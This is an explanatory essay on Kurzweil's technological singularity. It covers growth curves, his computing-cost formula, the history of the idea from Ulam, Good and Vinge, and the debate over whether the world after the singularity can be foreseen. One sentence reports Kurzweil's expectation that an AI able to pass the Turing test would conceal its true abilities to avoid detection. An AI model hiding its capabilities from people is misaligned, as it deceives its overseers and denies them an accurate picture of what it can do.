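# Kurzweil's technological singularity and whether an unpredictable far future is worth planning for

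## What the singularity is and why it raises a question about planning

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works on AI at Google, popularized the idea and expects the period to arrive around 2045. Some people conclude that if change keeps speeding up, nobody can picture the world of 2080, so planning for it is wasted effort. Others answer that people have to plan anyway and can do so without a forecast.

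The argument continues. In October 2026, Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power and put it 20 years away. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected views on the singularity from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Kurzweil.

### Lines, exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period, like savings in a drawer that increase by $100 a month. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose two quantities start at 1, and at each step one increases by 1 and the other doubles. After ten steps they are 11 and 1,024, and after thirty they are 31 and a little over a billion.

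Kurzweil makes the point with a parable in the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). A lake owner stays home to make sure lily pads don't smother his fish. The pads double every few days, yet month after month he sees only small patches. With less than 1 percent of the lake covered, he takes his family on vacation. A few weeks later he comes back to a lake full of pads and dead fish. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the cover 128-fold and 1/128 of the lake is about 0.8 percent. The owner's mistake looks forgivable, since seven-eighths of the water was still open three doublings before the pads covered the lake.

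An exponential curve looks straight over a short stretch, and Kurzweil thinks this is why even experts assume the current pace of change will continue.

Unlike the lily pads in the parable, real ones would crowd each other and slow down before they filled the lake. Their cover would follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off near the limit. The simplest equation for it is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the area covered, K is the largest area the pads can cover and r is the growth rate when pads are few. While N is tiny, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. Growth is fastest when N is half of K, and it falls toward zero as N approaches K. It is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential using only the early data. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology reaches a limit, but he claims that a new one then takes over and the overall trend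 continues.

Some kinds of growth are faster than exponential. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and Kurzweil believes that computing has grown this way. Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because it would reach infinity at a finite date.

### What the metaphor borrows

Only that last kind of growth contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a function breaks down. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x. At x = 0.1, y is 10; at x = 0.001, it is 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and at zero it has no value. If x were the time left until 2045 and y the level of technology, technology would grow without limit as that year approached.

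Kurzweil doesn't claim that growth will become infinite. Exponential and double exponential curves stay finite at every date, and *The Six Epochs* states explicitly that growth rates will too, though they will be so steep that they look vertical to people without enhanced brains. The date 2045 is therefore Kurzweil's judgment of when the pace will have left unaided people behind, not the solution of an equation. What he calls the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, is also a matter of judgment. Where it seems to fall depends on the scale of the graph, and on a logarithmic scale an exponential is a straight line with no knee.

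Physicists use "singularity" for the center of a black hole, where, in theory, the matter of a collapsed star reaches zero volume and infinite density and the known laws of physics stop working. Light cannot escape from inside the surrounding boundary, called the event horizon, so nobody outside can see in. The metaphor combines runaway growth, from mathematics, with the failure of known laws and a blocked view, from physics. Of these, the blocked view is the one that matters for planning. Kurzweil (2024) writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that he chose the image because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift, but he adds that they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

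### How the word reached technology

In his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Kurzweil prints the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of a talk with a friend, and it does not mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term. Close to such a point, a function comes as near as you like to every possible value, so knowing that you are close tells you almost nothing about the value you will find. This meaning would suit the idea of an unpredictable future better than the function 1/x, whose magnitude simply grows without limit near zero, but Ulam does not record whether von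 Neumann had it in mind.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then no longer need to work. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, depending on whether people had given the machines the aim of serving them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its lasting name, "intelligence explosion", and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and he concluded that the first of them would be the last invention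 people ever need to make.

Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Kurzweil's chapter quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, while Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted the same lines in 1993. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

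Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and first put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the *Omni* passage in its entry for "singularity". Vinge wrote that once machines smarter than people exist, the world will pass beyond human understanding, so a novelist who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the setting intelligible.

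Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to concern ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

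Kurzweil contributed dates to the idea of the singularity. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He treats passing the test as the arrival of human-level AI. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the definition at the head of this section and dated the singularity to 2045. He kept both dates in 2024, saying in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that he was sticking with 2045, though the 2029 milestone would probably come early.

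Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029, and people to have connected their brains to computers in the cloud by 2045, multiplying their intelligence millions of times. He also expects that an AI able to pass the test will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and will have to hide this to avoid giving itself away. By Vinge's definition, something very like the singularity would then have begun around 2029, about sixteen years before Kurzweil's date.

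### Three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organization. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect change at the pace they have lived through, but technology feeds on itself and speeds up | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
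| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the world that follows will differ in kind from this one | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman one will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

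The "more than one" in the bottom row matters for the same reason it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, a single improvement yields about ten in all and the process stops. If it leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred improvements.

The core claims are compatible. Technology that speeds up its own progress is more likely to produce smarter minds soon, and those minds would make the world strange and use their intelligence to improve themselves. The strong claims contradict one another. Extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 means forecasting a world that, on the strong event-horizon view, can't be forecast. It also contradicts the strong explosion view, on which progress should have jumped to the speed of electronics by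 then. The strong explosion and event-horizon views conflict too, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, because claiming that superhuman minds will rapidly improve themselves is predicting what they will do.

An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, gave a rival definition of the singularity as the midpoint of an S-curve, when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. Yudkowsky dismisses this definition, objecting that nothing follows from it. But something does follow for a planner, because a world past that midpoint becomes easier to forecast with each decade.

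### From acceleration to despair about planning

The pessimistic argument has three links. Change accelerates. Therefore nobody can imagine the far future. Therefore planning for it is worthless.

Kurzweil holds the strong form of the argument's first claim, that progress is accelerating, and attaches dates to it. Vinge's 1993 paper also starts from this acceleration, and Yudkowsky lists it among the core claims about the singularity.

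The conclusion of the second link, at least, is Vinge's. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He based this on the arrival of minds smarter than ours, not on acceleration alone. The distinction matters because acceleration alone need not make the future unpredictable. Money at compound interest grows faster every year, yet a bank can calculate the balance decades ahead to the cent. Kurzweil reasons about technology in the same way, treating smooth acceleration as what makes forecasts possible. In *The Six Epochs* he wrote that he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and he thought people could make meaningful statements about life on the other side. In 2024 he conceded that nobody can describe that life with confidence, which is a much weaker claim than that it is unimaginable.

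Retellings tend to blur Kurzweil's view that the future after the singularity is hard to imagine with Vinge's view that it is impossible to foresee. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on Kurzweil, defines his singularity as the point after which technology moves so fast that it is hard to imagine what comes next. Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion, since he describes a shift too profound to comprehend easily. The pessimistic argument about planning, however, depends on Vinge's view.

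Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil concludes that planning is pointless. Vinge thought the singularity was unstoppable if it was possible, but he insisted that people are free to set its initial conditions and so make some outcomes less hostile than others, even if the right nudge is hard to identify. Kurzweil writes that the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "warrant careful planning". Good's condition that the machine be docile also effectively requires planning. Yudkowsky's organization, formerly called the Singularity Institute, said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would come but wanted to make the consequences good, and that intervening would be pointless only if the outcome were already fixed.

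The third link therefore comes from elsewhere. An early example appears in a 1994 satire in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, which mocked people who talked excitedly about the singularity and about how pointless it was to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics and genetic engineering. The satire shows that the attitude existed by then, but not that anyone had seriously defended it.

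## Kurzweil's case that change accelerates along forecastable curves

Kurzweil began charting technology to plan his products. As an inventor in the 1970s, he saw that a product has to suit the market and components that exist when it goes on sale, often years after it is conceived. In *The Power of Ideas* (2005), the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when engineers can get them to work. So he fitted curves to the progress of processors, memory and communications, and designed products around the parts he expected to be available. By the late 1990s he had developed the curves into a theory of all technology and of the biological evolution that came before it.

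### The law of accelerating returns

The theory's central claim is that technology speeds its own improvement, so its power grows at least exponentially. Kurzweil (2001) begins his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* with tools. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Better computers bring the next improvement sooner, and if the speed of improvement stays proportional to the level already reached, growth is exponential.

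As computing gets cheaper and more useful, companies and governments spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further. In the 2005 chapter hosted by the Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil notes that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by the time he wrote, it took in more than a trillion dollars a year and had correspondingly large research budgets. He concludes that the growth rate itself rises, making the growth double exponential.

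Critics of this kind of extrapolation often cite Australia's rabbits, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil answers that technology advances through a succession of S-curves, in which a new method, which he calls a "paradigm", takes over when the old one nears its limit. For example, manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then the industry moved to transistors.

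This last step is the most important to Kurzweil's argument and the least supported. Better tools and bigger budgets make it more likely that somebody will find a successor to an exhausted method, but they can't guarantee that one exists. Kurzweil relies on precedent, since by his count computing had already changed methods at least four times without slowing down. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, and in 2001 he expected that limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

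He also applies the law to biological evolution and early technology. On his account, evolution has always sped up because it uses the products of each stage to build the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a basic change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001, he thought, only a few years.

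### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He took 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and calculated how many instructions per second each delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upward, so the growth was faster than exponential. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling about every year.

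The trend runs through five methods: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, had called Moore's law a set of industry expectations and goals, which would mean that chipmakers met it because they had agreed to aim for it. But the trend began before there were any chipmakers, so it can't have started that way.

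Kurzweil fitted this formula to the machines, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve shows $1,000 buying 10^−5 calculations per second in 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The doubling time along the curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, close to the three doubling times he describes. He uses famous machines, which are a reasonable sample of the best computers of each period but a poor guide to what most people were using.

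He finds similar curves in genome sequencing and the growth of the Internet. In 1990, when biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, many thought that finishing it in 15 years was hopeless. But if output doubles every year, the whole genome is done in the fourteenth year. The Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers over two years in the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The public noticed a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years.

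The smoothness of these curves impresses Kurzweil because every point on them results from rivalry, luck and failure. He therefore claims to forecast totals, such as how much computing $1,000 will buy, but not which company will sell it. He thinks slumps and political fights barely disturb the totals. He says the American economy returned after the Great Depression to where it would have been without it. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he compares ethical disputes over biotechnology to stones in a stream, with the water running around them.

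### The model, worked through

Kurzweil supports the curves with a small mathematical model, in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V is the computing power a dollar buys, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = C1·W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = C2·V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = C1·C2. The solution is W = W0·e^(kt), where W0 is the initial knowledge. This is simple exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

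To get the upward bend, he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially by itself: N = e^(at). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both power and spending:

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate is k·e^(at), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from time 0 to time t gives the natural logarithm of W/W0, so

W = W0·exp((k/a)(e^(at) − 1))

where exp(x) means e^x. That is a double exponential.

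The 2001 essay gives a different answer at this point, a formula whose exponent contains only t², so that knowledge grows like e^(ct²). Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, but its growth rate rises only linearly, so it falls far short of one. The error didn't affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the right form apart from a constant factor.

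Neither formula ever reaches infinity, but W does under the slightly different assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, dW/dt = kW². Then 1/W falls at the steady rate k, which gives W = W0/(1 − kW0t). This growth is called hyperbolic, and it becomes infinite at t = 1/(kW0), when the denominator is zero. The table shows all four cases with W0 = 1 and with k and a both 0.1 a year, constants chosen for illustration.

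| Years elapsed | Plain exponential | 2001 formula (t squared) | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 30 | 20 | 8,100 | 190 million | none |
| 50 | 148 | 72 billion | 10^64 | none |

Kurzweil works through the squared case in the appendix and rejects it. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem finite, and he thinks the data match a double exponential. In *Epilogue* (2005), the close of the same book, he estimates that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second, an enormous but finite number.

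The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that spending in Kurzweil's model grows on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to knowledge. Yet Kurzweil's verbal argument is that success attracts money. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², and the model would produce the infinity that Kurzweil rules out.

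Sandberg thinks any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because growth would be double exponential again if spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge. Kurzweil defended such a logarithm in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. His example was that when the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by much less than double. But Sandberg shows that the infinity returns if spending rises with the square of the logarithm, and it is hard to see what data could distinguish the two.

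One of Kurzweil's charts also points toward hyperbolic growth. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The points lie near a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. At the two ends of the line, the gap before the next event is roughly half the time between the event and the drawing of the chart. The early gap is two billion years out of about four billion, and the late one is the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web, out of about 28. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to nothing around 2005 and the rate of events would become infinite. Kurzweil reads the line as evidence of continual acceleration but doesn't conclude that the rate would become infinite.

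Kurzweil's explanation also conflicts with his own numbers. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. Between the 1940s and 2005, the doubling time of computing fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled. Over the same period, by his own description, the industry grew from a handful of projects to a trillion dollars a year. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to spending, it would have increased thousands of times over. Each extra dollar must have bought less and less improvement, which the model leaves out. His equations also imply that people can influence the curve, because if spending stops growing, a is zero and the double exponential becomes an ordinary one.

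### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical change, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every ten years. This is much slower than the yearly doubling of computing power. From this estimate he draws his most quoted conclusion, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

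The figure depends on how one counts. If all of each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first decade yields 20 years of progress at the initial rate, the second 40, the third 80, and so on to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. This overstates progress if the rate rises gradually during each decade. With continuous growth, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

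Kurzweil doesn't show his calculation, but he seems to have used closing rates, because they roughly reproduce his other figures. *Escape velocity*, Brand's summary of a talk Kurzweil gave for the Long Now Foundation, gives 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100. Closing rates give 10,220 and 20,460.

| Claim | Kurzweil's figure | Counting closing rates | Continuous growth |
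|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | about 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 20 years (25 in 2001) | 20 years | 14 years |
| 21st century compared with the 20th | about 1,000 times | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
| Progress in the first 25 years | 100 years | 100 years | 67 years |
| Time taken by the first "20 years" of progress, then the next | 14 years, then 7 | 10 years, then 5 | 12.5 years, then 6.6 |

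He used the 25-year figure to answer a Nobel laureate who had said on a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it needed a century of work at the current pace, but said this would take 25 calendar years. With continuous growth, it would take 30. The 14-year and 7-year steps, which also appear in his *Futurist* article *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), are closer to continuous growth than to closing rates, so he appears to mix two methods in one paragraph of the book.

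None of this weakens Kurzweil's forecast much. The ratio of 1,024 between the two centuries is the same either way, because it is ten doublings. The forecast depends more on whether all ten doublings happen. If each decade is counted at its closing rate, the last decade alone supplies half of the 20,460 years. If the rate doubled until 2050 and then held steady, the century would bring a little over 2,000 years of progress, a tenth of what he forecasts. But his law also implies that the ten-year doubling time should itself get shorter, so by his own reasoning 20,000 is an underestimate. A "year of progress" also has no agreed unit, and the paradigm-shift rate depends on which changes somebody counts as basic.

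### Why large errors move the dates so little

To turn computing power into dates for human-level machines, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain (2 × 10^16 calculations per second) around 2023. Around 2049, it buys the computing power of all humanity, which he rounds to ten billion brains (2 × 10^26 calculations per second).

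Kurzweil acknowledges that these inputs could be badly wrong, but argues that on an exponential curve, multiplying the target only adds years to the date. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than he thinks, computers need about ten more doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, and less on his curve, where doublings get faster. By 2005 he estimated that matching the brain takes 10^16 calculations per second if a machine only has to reproduce what each region does, and 10^19 if it has to simulate the details of every neuron and connection. By his formula, computers reach the lower figure in 2023 and the higher one in 2031.

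The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it explains both why disputes over the exact figure for the brain never worried Kurzweil and how he dated the singularity. If $1,000 of hardware matches the human race in 2049, a trillion dollars of hardware would match a billion human races. The appendix predicts machine intelligence billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before the middle of the century, and *The Singularity Is Near* uses much the same reasoning to put the singularity at 2045.

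But the delays are small only if doubling is fast. With a doubling time of sixteen months instead of a year, a thousandfold error causes a delay of about 13 years. The argument also covers only hardware. Kurzweil says enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, which also requires software. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get that software was to scan the brain and copy its design, with robots the size of blood cells traveling through its capillaries by 2030. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces his timetable to brain scanners whose resolution doubled every year and databases that grew as fast. A curve for scanner resolution doesn't predict when people will understand the scans, so his date for the software could be wrong by any number of years.

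Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from. *The Singularity Is Nearer* credits recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Kurzweil recalls the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that more layers would overcome the weaknesses of the early versions. Rosenblatt died before he could test this. For decades such networks needed more computing and data than anyone could afford, but between 1969 and 2016 the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about 2.8 billion times. The hardware curve turned out to matter even more than Kurzweil's 2001 argument required.

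### Seeing past the singularity

Kurzweil wasn't always confident that he could see beyond machines as intelligent as people. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, stopped at that point, and in the 2005 prologue he admits that he found it difficult to look further. In the Edge talk he says he no longer sees such machines as a "final spectre". He began to describe what comes after them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, about ten years after the first book.

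Kurzweil's argument for foresight rests on the human ability to build models. In the epilogue he notes that physicists draw conclusions about black holes although nobody has been inside one. He argues that people can likewise draw conclusions about a civilization that, on his curves, would perform 10^60 calculations a second by 2099, although a single human brain is limited to between 10^16 and 10^19. In the prologue he responds to the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's surely is. Kurzweil replies that scientists have already modeled neurons and substantial regions of the brain.

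He adds that the coming intelligence will still represent human civilization, since people will make it and merge with it. If so, its members won't be complete strangers. He predicts that most experience will take place in virtual reality and that most intelligence will be nonbiological. He expects people who choose to remain as they are to live among machines that look to them like devoted servants, though serving them will use only a trivial part of the machines' capacity.

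Kurzweil's curves support some of these predictions better than others. If the curves hold, and if computing power translates into intelligence, then most intelligence will be nonbiological. But the curves give no reason to expect that the machines will be devoted to humans. Physicists can reason about black holes because they have tested their equations outside one, whereas Kurzweil's equations predict only calculations per dollar, not what the machines will want. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled," which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that it will be devoted to humans.

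Kurzweil kept his predicted dates in 2024, but the curve he based them on had changed. His new chart of computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, whereas in 2001 he put it at about a year and getting shorter. His old formula implies that computing per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he reports growth of about 11,200-fold. He has also cut his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^14 calculations a second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure, which more than offsets the roughly twentyfold shortfall in computing per dollar.

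The switch to a new method of computing is late, too. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, possibly made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. In his 2024 book, he still places the physical limits of transistors in the future. He once applied his law of accelerating returns to every evolutionary process, but he now states it for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

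Kurzweil has also narrowed his claim to foresight. Since his 2024 concession about life after the singularity, he has focused on the transitions leading up to it, because he thinks people who anticipate them can help make the final approach safe.

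## Vinge's case that no one can foresee a world run by smarter minds

Unlike Kurzweil, Vinge thought nobody could ever foresee life after the singularity. He expected minds smarter than ours to drive events, and he doubted that people could follow what such minds were doing, let alone predict it.

### Faster minds and stronger minds

Vinge began his 1993 argument by noting that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution on living creatures. People can test solutions in their heads, which Vinge reckoned lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers would run the same kind of test faster still. Once such computers did the world's research, Good's intelligence explosion would follow.

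Vinge's case depends on "strong superhumanity", minds that differ from ours in kind, because faster minds alone wouldn't make the future unforeseeable. He called a mind like ours that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to go no further. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. If strongly superhuman minds ran the world, people would have to throw out the models they had built by watching each other, which is why he wrote of an "opaque wall". Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "singularity", calls this one the prediction horizon, the point past which people can no longer foresee events.

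Vinge used stronger words in interviews. He told *Wired* in 1995 that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark included in Elon University's collection of old predictions. Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints an analogy from 1997. Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to that year, somebody could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless".

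Twain could not have predicted antibiotics or television, but he could have understood an explanation of them, which a goldfish could not. Vinge thought that people had always been in Twain's position and that the singularity would put them in the goldfish's. Twain's position is already a serious problem for planning, though, because a planner needs the explanation in advance, when nobody can give it.

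### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had already made an argument about Twain's position. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can foretell its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

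Popper's argument depends on the claim that no predictor, whether a person, a machine or a whole society, can work out its own future results ahead of time, because it would then already have them. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a man in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will one day invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that no one can invent it in the future because he has just invented it himself.

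Popper held that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. Everyone who will turn 60 in 2080 is already alive, so demographers can estimate their number, barring a catastrophe or a great change in medicine. Nobody can predict in the same way what those people will use for energy. Popper also allowed conditional predictions. An engineer can know how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon without knowing when one will come.

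Popper's argument undercuts forecasts of what people will discover with more computing. It doesn't refute Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy, since that forecast concerns a total, not a discovery. Popper also warned that a trend is not a law. Population growth, for example, might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade if the conditions behind it changed.

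This argument doesn't imply a particular date beyond which the future can't be foreseen. It applied in 1900 as much as it does now, and it would apply to superhuman minds too, since they couldn't know their own discoveries in advance. People have always planned under this kind of ignorance. To show that the singularity makes it much worse, Vinge needed a further argument about the gap between weaker and stronger minds.

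### The chess version

Chess illustrates the further argument. Suppose a beginner could predict, unaided, every move that a world champion would make. She could then play as well as the champion by making the moves she predicted. She can't play that well, so she can't predict all the moves. The same reasoning applies to any activity in which skill means choosing well, so nobody can foresee every choice of a mind that is better at choosing than they are.

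This argument is logically sound, but it shows only that the beginner will miss some of the moves. She will guess many of them correctly, because a player whose queen is taken usually takes back. But her errors compound. If she has a one-in-two chance of guessing each move, her chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion. She may therefore predict the next move fairly well without being able to predict the final position.

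### The exchange of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, which he thought had not been critically examined. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did, but that I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who were among those invited, did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. Brin, Broderick, Bostrom and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

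The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate things, and that Vinge seemed to believe in all of them:

- **Verticality:** technology at some point develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates superhuman AI.
- **Unpredictability:** past some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

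Bostrom doubted that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable, even if the other two claims were true. He called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means nobody could ever know anything about that world, and noted that it would leave people no reason to try to steer toward a good outcome.

These claims, like Yudkowsky's three schools, can be true independently of each other. A machine that outperformed every scientist would show that superintelligence is possible, but not that the future is unforeseeable. Sandberg similarly writes, in a survey reprinted in the same book, that historical growth curves probably cannot provide evidence for or against a prediction horizon.

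Hanson disputed Vinge's goldfish analogy. He questioned whether creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, each unable to understand anything much above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. People are general systems, and so are some very stupid computer programs, which can take in almost anything that somebody explains to them in enough detail. Hanson concluded that people could understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He thought people's view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall as Vinge believed.

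Hanson's argument answers the goldfish comparison well but is a weaker defense of forecasting, because people would understand a smarter mind only "eventually". Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second. A person could check each position by hand and understand every step, but at one position a minute, following one second of the program's work would take 19 years. People can understand how a mind works and still be unable to predict what it will do in time to act on the prediction. The argument puts people back in Twain's position, which is better than the goldfish's but still uncomfortable.

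A model by Hamacher, described in Sandberg's survey, supports Hanson's picture of fog, in which the view gets steadily worse with distance. In the model, supply and demand repeatedly reset a price. With some supply and demand curves the price becomes chaotic, and any error in the starting figures grows exponentially. If the error doubles every round, a forecaster who starts out wrong by 1 percent loses track of the price after about seven rounds, and one who starts out a hundred times more accurate loses track after about thirteen. Better information therefore helps a little. The model doesn't involve superhuman minds, but a superhuman mind would face the same limit, though it might measure the starting figures better.

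The futurist Alexander Chislenko thought the horizon depended on the observer. He wrote that most people have never had a working model of how technology and society develop together, so for them the singularity has already arrived. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer.

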